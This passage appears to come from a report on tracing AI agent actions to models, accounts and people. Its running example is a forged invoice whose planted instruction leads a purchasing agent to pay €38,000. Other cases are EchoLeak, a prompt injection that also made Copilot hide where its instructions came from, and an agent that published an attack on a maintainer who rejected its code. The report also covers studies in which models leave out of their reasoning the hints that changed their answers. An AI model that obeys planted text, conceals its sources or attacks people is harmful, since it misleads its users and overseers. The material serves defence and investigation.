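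If the claimed model's answers typically have a total surprise of 120, with a standard deviation of 10, an answer with a total of 155 scores 3.5. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers a little more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch.

An evaluation of this test covered 26 honest services that offered one of two open-weight models, and six substitute models. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

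In the other three settings, the substitute was the previous version of the claimed model, and in one of them the test never detected the substitution. This is a serious weakness for an investigator, who may well need to distinguish consecutive versions of a model.

Outsiders can't use this test on models whose weights are secret. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid the problem by comparing the suspect service with one they trust. They repeatedly ask both to pick a letter, number or colour, and compare how often each answer comes up. They tested 16 models in 240 combinations, and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. A changed system prompt can also make the answers differ, so a failed test does not prove that the provider switched models.

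Bruckner used similar one-word questions in four languages and collected answers from 165 models. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the test rejects 7.3% of genuine matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones. This makes it useful for checking a claim about one model but not for identifying a model among many, since about 12 of the other 164 models would also match. The test can also name a model's family, such as Qwen or Llama, but it was right only 59.5% of the time.

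All of these tests examine what a service does now. If the provider has gone back to the genuine model since the forged invoice, a test today will find nothing wrong. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test questions and treat them differently from ordinary requests.

### Fingerprints that developers build in

A developer can make a model identifiable in advance by training a secret response, or fingerprint, into it. For example, the model might learn to answer one odd question with eight random letters. A model without this training would have a 1 in 26⁸ chance, or about 1 in 209 billion, of producing those letters by chance. Unlike a watermark, which is present in everything the model writes, the fingerprint appears only when someone asks the right question.

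An accidental match is therefore very unlikely. But later training may remove the learned answer from the model, so a missing fingerprint doesn't rule out a suspect model. If the secret leaks, somebody could also train the same response into an unrelated model to cast suspicion on the developer. As Miao and colleagues note, the method also depends on the model's owner, and an investigator can't add a fingerprint after the incident.

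### Testing whether one model descends from another

Most people who adapt an open-weight model train it further on their own data, which changes its hash but preserves many of the patterns in its outputs. A descent test checks whether a suspect model's outputs resemble those of a possible ancestor more than chance would explain.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports results on 176 models for one such test, published by Nikolic and colleagues in 2025. The test found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, an investigator who compared a suspect model with 10,000 unrelated ones could still expect about four false matches.

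*Stemma* (2026) warns that falsely claiming one model descends from another can do serious legal and reputational damage. Its benchmark therefore measures how many related pairs a test finds when it wrongly matches only 1% of unrelated pairs. The benchmark includes compressed models and models trained to imitate another's answers, which an investigator is likely to encounter.

A model can also have several ancestors, because people sometimes merge the weights of two models into one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a list of models instead of a single best match. In a trial with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the test achieved 96% coverage and listed 2.1 models on average.

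The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) may be easier to defend in court, because its false-positive rate has a mathematical guarantee. Developers normally shuffle their training data randomly, and models remember later examples better than earlier ones. If a suspect model's recall follows one developer's order in this way, it probably descends from that developer's model, since an unrelated model would show that pattern only by chance. One version of the test needs only text the model has written, so it could help when the forger's emails are all the police have. The developer must have kept a record of the training order.

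### How a provider could prove which model ran

Even a perfect behavioural test can't show which model produced a particular tool call last month. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. They say AI forensics lacks this tool. Providers could create this link in several ways, at very different costs.

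One way is to use trusted hardware, a chip with a secret key built in. The chip hashes the program and the weights as they load, then signs a statement that links those hashes to a request and its answer. The investigator has to trust the chip's maker but not the provider. The provider needs suitable chips and has to hash the weights each time it loads the model. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes just over eight minutes.

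Recomputation needs no special chip. The provider saves the input, the output and the settings, and a checker with the same weights calculates how likely the model was to write that output. This is faster than writing the answer, because the checker can score all the words at once. *API-TAIL* uses a similar calculation for scoring, which took 0.6 to 2.4 seconds of one processor's time per answer with models of around 30 billion weights.

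The checker must have the model's weights, so a company that keeps its model secret would have to give an auditor access. Recomputation also works badly for short, predictable outputs. Almost any competent model would write the same request to transfer €38,000, so an investigator can't tell from the text alone which one wrote it. The provider would have to save the probabilities the model calculated at the time. Customers can't always save these themselves. OpenAI, for example, doesn't reveal them for GPT-6 Astra.

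A cryptographic proof would let an AI company show which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The company publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights, and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. A model with 27 billion weights does roughly 54 billion calculations for each token, or about 27 trillion for a 500-token answer, and the proof has to cover all of them. This method therefore needs the most computing of the three and is a poor fit for an agent that makes thousands of tool calls a day.

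### Open-weight models on private machines

None of these proofs will exist if the forger downloaded an open-weight model and ran it at home. There is no provider to keep a log, and the forger has no reason to make a record that could be used in court.

If the police seize the computer, they can compute the model file's hash, which will match a public copy if the forger used a popular download without changing it. The file's header may also contain details of the calibration data, which can include a file path from the computer where someone compressed the model. Liu and Tsai found such details in 62 of the 198 compressed files they examined. The scaffold may have saved transcripts, as the OpenClaw assistant did in Gruber and Hilgert's tests. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the processor's memory may be overwritten between one request and the next, and that the full text the model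 received is usually lost unless the software saved it.

Without the computer that ran the agent, investigators have to rely on traces the agent left elsewhere, such as emails, requests in a victim's logs, and the account used to rent a server. A model-sharing site may have records of who downloaded the model, but many people download a popular model, and any of them can pass on a copy.

Investigators can download the weights of an open-weight model too. This advantage lets them run tests that would be impossible from outside with a secret model, and compare the suspect's text with what the original model would have written. The results may show which model the forger used, but not who the forger is.

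### Would registration at release help?

A government could require developers to register an open-weight model before publishing it. The registry might hold the model's name, its hashes, a contact at the developer and perhaps a secret fingerprint.

The argument for registration is that it would make the first step of an investigation quick and reliable. Police could look up a seized file in the registry and ask the developer how it trained the model. Developers would have little extra work to do, since a signed list of hashes already contains much of what a registry needs. If people who publish compressed versions also had to register the settings they used, investigators could link many of those files to the originals.

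Opponents can reply that a criminal only has to change one weight to get a hash that isn't in the registry. Criminals would stay out of it, as with a gun register, and people who publish from abroad might not have to join. The work would fall mainly on honest developers, including hobbyists. Liu and Tsai examined only the most popular collections, and those 198 came from 61 publishers. Identical copies also share a hash, so police couldn't use the registry to find the person who ran a particular copy.

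Registration wouldn't catch a careful criminal, as its opponents rightly say, but many offenders probably use a popular file without modifying it. For those cases, model-sharing sites already publish much of the information a registry would hold. Registration would help most when a developer withdraws a model or a site deletes it. Descent tests compare a suspect model with the original, so a registry that kept a copy of the original's weights would let investigators run these tests years later.

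## How can an agent's action be tied to a deployment, an account and a person?

Once investigators know which model requested the €38,000 transfer, they still have to find the deployment, the account and the person who set the agent to work. Several schemes could help by attaching an identifier to an agent's actions, but most identify only a company or a product, and a person's name can disappear as soon as one agent hands work to another.

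### An identifier for every running instance

D-417, the number on the furniture company's payment requests, identifies a deployment, so forty copies of the purchasing agent would all share it. The identifier that Chan and colleagues propose in *IDs for AI Systems* is more specific, with one part for the system and another for the instance, or run. In the invoice case, the options would look like this:

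| Identifier in the bank's log | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| The product's name | Every company that uses the product |
| D-417 | Forty runs of one deployment |
| D-417:23 | One run, with its own transcript |

Chan and colleagues suggest linking each identifier, as a start, to the developer's description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the identifiers of any instances that it created or that created it.

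These links between instances could be especially useful to investigators because an agent can divide a job among other agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of a fraudster whose agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, to make scam calls. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, follow the links back to the original agent and find the user who started it.

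Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get the same result by tracing IP addresses, which identify internet connections, so the IDs might only save time. But they point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that IP addresses can change and several users can share one. The IDs would therefore help most when many agents run in the same data centre.

An AI company can assign IDs only to the instances it knows about. If a user's software combines the answers of two companies' agents, the companies may not notice that a third system exists. People who run a model on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that they could get one from an automatic service, like the one that gives websites free security certificates.

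### How an agent signs a web request

Websites usually recognise an agent by the name its software sends or by its IP address. Anyone can copy the name, and a cloud company may rent the same data-centre address to one customer after another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing a scheme called Web Bot Auth that uses digital signatures instead. It builds on *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), which sets out a general method for signing web requests.

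The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to look up prices on the timber supplier's website. Under the draft, this happens:

1. The furniture company creates a pair of keys in advance. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
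2. When the agent requests a page, its software puts together the details to sign. They include the name of the supplier's site, the address of the public key, the current time and an expiry time.
3. The software signs these details with the secret key and sends the signature along with the request.
4. The supplier's site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
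5. The site treats the request as verified, invalid or, if it couldn't get the key, unverified. It then decides whether to serve the page.

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed those details. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another.

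The draft requires the signature to cover the site's name but not the particular page, so anyone who intercepts a signature that covers only the required parts can reuse it elsewhere on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. The signature also doesn't have to cover the body of the request, which is where a payment order would normally put the amount. If the bank accepted orders signed this way, the same signature could be valid for €38 and for €38,000. Any agent that makes payments should prevent this by including a hash of the body in what it signs.

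If a thief copies the secret key, the company can remove the matching public key from its website. But any site that has stored a copy of the public key will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it refreshes that copy.

A signed request can normally be traced to a company or service, because Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, which sites could use to track them. The operator of a website that receives a harmful request from ChatGPT's agent would know to contact OpenAI, which would then have to find the account in its own records.

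An agent can also reach a site through another service, as the agents that used urlquery.net did. The site then receives a request from the service. The draft lets the service add its own signature and pass on the agent's, which would show that both were involved. But the two signatures wouldn't prove that the agent had authorised the service to act for it.

### How many agents identify themselves

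*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that, at the end of 2025, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published a stable name and a list of IP addresses that websites could check. Six used the name of an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local IP addresses, so they looked like human visitors.

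For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI system. They didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may still tell people. Products for businesses often let the customer decide whether the agent does this.

Some companies seem not to want websites to recognise their agents. Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

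Signing has spread since then. According to CHEQ, a security company, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its agents' requests, Google started in June, and Amazon has added signing to a browser that its customers' agents can use. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, is working with OpenAI and Amazon on the same technology.

These announcements don't reveal how much agent traffic is signed. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of its agent's requests are, and advises websites to keep checking names and IP addresses as well.

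### Credentials that name the agent and the person

A signature from the furniture company's website would tell the bank nothing about the finance director. For that, the agent needs a delegated credential, a signed statement that names both the agent and the person it acts for. The purchasing agent's might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Person | Finance director, employee 112 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, D-417:23 |
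| Permission | Pay matching invoices up to €50,000 |
| Expires | 18:00 today |
| Signed by | The company's login service |

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It extends the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

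In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains part of that login technology, warned against letting an agent log in as its user, because the service's records would then attribute all of the agent's actions to the user. It recommended credentials that show the agent is acting on the user's behalf.

The difference matters most when several agents are involved. Suppose the finance director starts the mail-sorting agent at 08:30 and tells it to have matching invoices paid. The agent marks the forged invoice as checked and passes it to the purchasing agent, which asks the bank for the transfer. The records might look like this:

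| Who receives the request | Record with one shared key | Record with delegated credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-sorting agent | Finance director | Finance director |
| Purchasing agent | Furniture company | Finance director, through the mail-sorting agent |
| Bank | Furniture company | Finance director, through the mail-sorting agent and the purchasing agent |

If the company's agents share a key, the director's name drops out of the records when the mail-sorting agent contacts the purchasing agent. After that, the records show only that somebody had the key, as with the credential that OpenAI's agents shared. Investigators might still work out what happened by comparing timestamps, but this is harder if several employees were using agents that morning.

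With delegated credentials, each agent can pass on all or part of its permission but can't add to it. The mail-sorting agent could allow the purchasing agent to pay one invoice for €38,000, but not one for €80,000. The standards that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed don't yet provide a way to verify a chain of such delegations, but *Who Governs the Machine?* describes one possible approach, recording each handover between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify.

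The director's name in the bank's record would show whose authority the agents were using, but not whether she had seen the invoice or wanted to pay it.

### Linking a payment to a person's approval

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a way to link each tool call to a message a person wrote. Each user's message carries a code computed with that user's secret key. A checkpoint on a separate computer, which the agent can't control, verifies the code, and every tool call must cite the latest message that passed. Text in an invoice can't pass as a message from the finance director, because it lacks a code computed with her key.

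This doesn't stop an injected instruction that stays within the director's own permissions, so the checkpoint also applies rules about what each person's agent may do. In a test with simulated banking tasks, the checkpoint blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had induced, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. The furniture company could have stopped the forgery with a rule against paying unfamiliar accounts, but someone would then have to approve every new supplier.

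The purchasing agent's actions are also hard to trace to a person because it normally starts automatically every morning. In such cases, Kodathala's system can treat an automatic process as the user. The records would then lead to a scheduled task, and investigators would have to find out who set it up.

Payment companies are developing their own signed approvals. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, these are called mandates. Buyers sign the exact purchase if they are present, or a set of limits in advance if they want the agent to act alone. Akamai names Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay as initiatives with a similar aim.

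For the forged invoice, an exact mandate would be good evidence that the director had approved that amount and recipient. A mandate signed in advance would show only that she had allowed payments of that kind, but it could still have prevented the loss if it had listed the suppliers' real bank accounts.

The US standards body NIST began work on these questions in February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. *Who Governs the Machine?* took the project as a sign that official US standards were coming. In August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), still listed agent identity standards as a gap.

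Reid and colleagues also explain that companies can't close this gap alone, because when agents work across company boundaries, some of the necessary controls are out of any one company's reach. The furniture company can make its own two agents use delegated credentials, but it can't make the bank read or keep them.

### From an account to a person

If the credentials don't name a person, investigators have to start from the account. An AI company's account records may include an email address, a payment card, and the times and IP addresses of logins. The card can lead investigators to a bank, which by law has to check its customers' identities. Some AI companies also check identities themselves. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a representative's government-issued ID before using some of its models.

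These records usually identify a business customer but not the person using the account. The AI company may know that the furniture company pays for the account, but only the furniture company can say which employee was using it.

Tracing a stolen account leads to the wrong person, like the bystander whose storage account OpenAI's agents used. Login records can help clear the victim, for instance if they show that someone used the account from an unfamiliar address while the owner was logged in elsewhere.

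A reseller buys access to a model under its own account and sells it to its own customers, so the AI company may see thousands of people as one customer. The AI company could ask the reseller to send a separate ID number for each customer. If the reseller doesn't, investigators depend on its records, which may be poor or held in a country that doesn't cooperate.

An account can also be in a false name, like the rental agreement for the truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Checking an ID document makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a straw buyer with a genuine document.

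*Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that ordinary keys don't guarantee who is operating an agent or which code it is running. It proposes that operators identify themselves with biometrics, such as a fingerprint, and that agents supply a cryptographic proof of the program they ran. A fingerprint check would make a stolen password much less useful, but it wouldn't stop a willing accomplice. It would also give criminals more personal data to steal, and people can't change their fingerprints after a leak.

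### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping.

The agent had an account on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, so people could connect the post with the rejected change. The maintainers could recognise the agent by its account name and block it, but Shambaugh couldn't tell from the name who was responsible.

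The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. Shambaugh says the operator ran it with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and switched between models from several providers. As a result, no single AI company could see everything the agent did.

Signed web requests would not have solved this, because the operator could have published a key under the same invented name. Instance IDs might have led to an account at each provider, and a payment card on any of those accounts might have led to the operator. But the operator controlled the software that would have had to pass the IDs to GitHub.

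The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh. The denial may well be true, since agents can do things their operators didn't ask for. To check it, an investigator would want to compare the operator's statement with the agent's full transcript and the providers' logs, but it is hard to demand records from an unidentified operator.

### Will only well-behaved agents carry identifiers?

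Meunier and Major accept that people who plan to cause harm won't use voluntary identifiers. They write that their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise their clients.

Identifiers can mislead people if nobody checks what they stand for. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

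Supporters can reply that websites could refuse agents that don't identify themselves. To do that, a website has to tell an unidentified agent from a person. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site and recorded visits by six kinds of agent, by people and by older web crawlers. Their software told them all apart with 100% accuracy, using the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, and how each visitor moved the mouse and typed.

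This accuracy may not carry over to ordinary websites. The software was identifying kinds of agent it had already encountered, and it needed time to observe them. After only three requests, it scored just over 60% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and an agent may have finished its task by then. Even a correct result identifies only the kind of agent, such as Claude's or Gemini's, and not its operator.

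Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, also found that they could distinguish all six agents they tested from people and from one another. Tools meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise. Yet some agents got past every defence on the test sites, including free protections from Cloudflare and puzzles meant to keep out bots. Websites could probably recognise many more agents than they do now, but these defences don't yet reliably keep unidentified agents out.

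A website could instead refuse every unsigned request, but it would turn away nearly all its human visitors, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is a machine or has something to hide.

Refusing unidentified agents is much more practical for a bank, which already requires its customers to identify themselves. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions and on services that let them contact people. Other services could limit how many requests an unidentified agent makes instead of blocking it.

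This seems a sensible compromise. The critics are largely right about the open web, where a determined criminal will find sites that accept unidentified agents. But a bank can block transfers above a certain amount unless the agent has a delegated credential.

The critics also overlook the harm that honest operators' agents can cause. The forger in the invoice case didn't need an agent, because the furniture company's own agent made the payment. An honest company has good reason to give its agents identifiers, since it will want to know which one went wrong.

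### Agents whose operators want to stay anonymous

Some people have good reasons to use an agent without giving their name. An employee might use one to send evidence of wrongdoing to a journalist, and someone with a violent partner might use one to look for a place to stay. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. It concludes that linking agents to legal identities may not be appropriate for every use.

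A requirement to identify agents could also shut out small operators. Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth, but a website might accept only the keys of a few large companies it recognises. People who run their own agents would then have to become customers of one of those companies.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and reveal it only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. Websites would learn only that a real person was responsible for the agent. Hackers could still steal the intermediary's list of names, or a government could demand it. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds. In Shambaugh's case, an intermediary could have forwarded his complaint to the operator immediately and kept the name private unless a court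 ordered its release.

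## What must be recorded to recover the chain of instructions?

An account may lead investigators to the furniture company, and a delegated credential may lead them to its finance director, but neither shows why the purchasing agent sent €38,000 to a forger. To find that out, investigators need a record of what the agents read and did, which the software has to make while the agents are working.

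### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrowed from the methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to investigate accidents. They divide the causes of an agent incident into three kinds and list the information that could test each one. For the forged invoice, the framework might look like this:

| Kind of cause | Possible example | Information that tests it |
|---|---|---|
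| System factor (how people built and trained the agent) | The system prompt had no rule about new bank accounts | System prompt, scaffold logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor (the task, tools and information the agent had) | The invoice contained a planted instruction | User's request, outside text, information about the tools |
| Cognitive error (a failure to notice, understand, decide or act correctly) | The agent overlooked the changed account number | The model's reasoning, answers and actions |

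The model's reasoning, its actions and the times of events can also help test for the other two kinds of cause. All three examples could apply to the same payment, and each suggests a different remedy. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe the agent's behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

The information falls into three groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Ezell and colleagues would limit the incident report to the exact model and system version, settings that aren't sensitive, a basic description of each tool and a redacted log. Developers and operators would keep the rest for investigators, including the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the change logs, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. The furniture company could therefore mention an emailed invoice in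 its report and keep the invoice itself for investigators.

### A log of the forged invoice

In the version of the case where the finance director starts the mail-sorting agent, the log covers two runs. Some facts stay the same throughout a run, so the log needs to record them only once:

| Run | Model version | System prompt | Account | Parent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-sorting agent, D-402:7 | M-3.1 | Version 8 | Finance director, employee 112 | None |
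| Purchasing agent, D-417:23 | M-3.1 | Version 12 | Company purchasing account | D-402:7, entry 5 |

The events themselves take nine entries:

| Entry | Time | Run | Text read, and its source | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:30:02 | D-402:7 | "Have matching invoices paid", from employee 112 | – | – |
| 2 | 09:11:15 | D-402:7 | – | Open the next email | Email with invoice 2291 |
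| 3 | 09:11:16 | D-402:7 | Invoice 2291, from an outside address | – | – |
| 4 | 09:11:48 | D-402:7 | – | Mark invoice 2291 as checked | Marked |
| 5 | 09:11:50 | D-402:7 | – | Send invoice 2291 to the purchasing agent | Run D-417:23 started |
| 6 | 09:11:52 | D-417:23 | "Checked, please pay", from D-402:7 | – | – |
| 7 | 09:12:20 | D-417:23 | Invoice 2291, from an outside address through D-402:7 | – | – |
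| 8 | 09:13:05 | D-417:23 | – | Find the matching order | Timber order for €38,000 |
| 9 | 09:14:00 | D-417:23 | – | Transfer €38,000 to the account on the invoice | Bank confirms |

An investigator can start from the transfer and work backwards. The purchasing agent had read the invoice and a message from the mail-sorting agent, which had read the same invoice and the director's request. The chain therefore has two starting points, the director and the forger. If the log is complete, the investigator can also see that neither agent looked up the supplier's usual bank account.

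Removing any one field leaves a question open:

| Field removed | Question that investigators can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Time | If the company made two transfers of €38,000 that day, which one in the bank's log is this? |
| Model version | Are the weights they are testing the ones that made the payment? |
| System prompt version | Had the company already added a rule about new bank accounts? |
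| Account | Whose permissions did each agent use? |
| Parent task | Did the purchasing agent start on its own schedule, or because of the director's request? |
| Source of text | Did an instruction come from the director, another agent or the forger? |
| Tool call | Did the model ask for this recipient, or did the scaffold change it? |
| Result | Did the money leave the account? |

The scaffold has to record the source of each text before combining the texts into one input for the model. Afterwards, a planted sentence may be hard to tell from a genuine instruction. The log also needs the text itself, or a reference to a saved copy, because a label such as "invoice 2291" doesn't show what a forger wrote in the invoice.

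Even these nine entries could miss an attack that began earlier. Suppose an email in the previous month had led the purchasing agent to save a note that the timber supplier had changed banks. On the morning of the payment, the log would show the agent reading its own note, but not the email behind it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, used input from 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain. They would extend what Ezell and colleagues ask for to include every read and write of the agent's memory and records of delegation between agents. An investigator could then trace the note back to the email.

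Pustozerova and colleagues also want to know which identity an agent used for each tool call, and how much freedom it had in practice as well as by design. For instance, the furniture company might have intended somebody to approve large payments, but the log would have to record whether anybody did.

### Following a task from one company to another

Inside one company, the parent-task field may be enough to connect two agents. Between companies, each of which keeps its own log, investigators need a number that appears in all of them. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines one. Each request carries a 32-character trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task, and a 16-character parent ID, which changes at every step. If the purchasing agent paid through an outside payment service, the numbers (shortened here) might be:

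| Request | Trace ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-sorting agent to purchasing agent | 0af7…319c | b7ad…3331 |
| Purchasing agent to payment service | 0af7…319c | 00f0…02b7 |
| Payment service to bank | 0af7…319c | b9c7…18e1 |

An investigator who finds the trace ID in the bank's log can ask the other companies for every record that contains it. The parent IDs show which request led to which.

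If the payment service doesn't pass the number on, a bank that follows the standard will create a new one. The furniture company's trace will then end at the payment service, and the bank's will seem to begin with the payment service's request. Investigators can still try to match the two traces by time and amount, but *ExecWeave* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, treats such matches as weaker evidence than a shared identifier. Matching would be little help if the payment service had sent several transfers of €38,000 that minute. The payment service could reconnect the two traces if it had recorded which incoming request led to which outgoing one.

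A company may also break the trace on purpose. W3C lets services start a new trace for privacy, though it asks companies to keep this to a minimum. It also warns that attackers can forge trace IDs. A trace ID is no use if nobody saved the events it identifies. Some systems record only a sample of requests to save money, and one that records 1 in 100 would probably miss the forged payment.

As a result, each company can see what its own agents did, but nobody can join the records. Reid and colleagues call this a "broken attribution chain." They recommend a shared way of identifying agents and a shared log, with each company signing the part that covers its own agents.

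Agent software is starting to carry trace numbers. The 28 July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, included a convention for them. The convention fixes the field names because traces would break if developers chose different ones, according to the protocol's design document.

### Whose task was it?

A trace number shows which events belong together, but it may not show who authorised them. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) explains that when agents communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol, each handover is a new request, so the next agent treats the intermediary as its caller.

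*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) argues that investigators can't reliably tell from ordinary logs and traces under whose authority an action was taken. If the director and the warehouse manager each gave the purchasing agent an invoice to pay, and the agent handled both in one batch, the trace would link both payments to the batch but wouldn't show who requested which.

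Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events meant to fit two different divisions of authority. The example doesn't work as printed, because both divisions assign the same three events to the first person. Their argument still holds, since nothing in the six records rules out a different division.

To recover the chain of instructions, a system must record a delegation ID as well as a trace ID. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, includes both because one delegation can lead to several traces, and one trace can contain work for several people. Mishra and Sharad add that the delegation ID needs rules about who may issue it and what its absence means. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a payment without a delegation ID can't tell whether the agent acted without a delegation or the software failed to record it.

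### What the EchoLeak advisories left out

The public usually sees far less than the nine entries in the invoice log. Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all to fix the flaw.

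The flaw became public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The entry's one-sentence description explains only that an attacker could use command injection to obtain information over a network. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft told customers it had fixed the problem on its own servers and that they did not need to act.

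An investigator would learn the product's name and the general type of attack from the INCIBE entry, but it gives no model version or system prompt, and no example of the text that Copilot received or the action it took. The source of that text would be especially important, because the attack also made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, told Goldman that the user therefore couldn't trace what had happened.

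Microsoft said no customers were affected. This may well be true, but the INCIBE entry lists nothing that customers could search for in their own email or logs.

Microsoft had good reason not to publish a working attack, since others could have adapted it for use against similar products. But it could have given investigators the details in confidence, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. The patch's change log, for example, would help investigators judge whether Microsoft had corrected the cause or only blocked one form of the attack.

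### What written reasoning adds

The model's reasoning can show how it interpreted a text, which a list of tool calls can't. If the purchasing agent wrote "the invoice says the new account is already approved, so I can skip the check", investigators would have a strong lead. If it wrote only "the amount matches the order", they couldn't safely rule out the planted sentence's influence, because models often leave out things that influenced them.

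To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer changes while the reasoning stays almost the same.

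*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% overall for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

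These percentages are imprecise because they depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also used exam questions, so they don't show how often an agent would mention a planted sentence in an invoice.

In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that logs only the answers will therefore lose many of these acknowledgments.

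Some researchers argue that a model's reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't fully reflect how the model reached its answer. That seems right for investigations too, provided that investigators treat a mention of the planted sentence as good evidence that the model noticed it, but the lack of a mention as only weak evidence that the sentence had no effect. Removing the sentence and running the agent again would be a better test of its effect.

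### Why a rerun can end differently

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one partly at random. Even at a temperature setting of zero, where it always picks the most probable token, the same input often produces different answers in practice.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The researchers sent it the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens.

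The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total:

- (0.1 + 100,000,000,000,000,000,000) − 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 = 0
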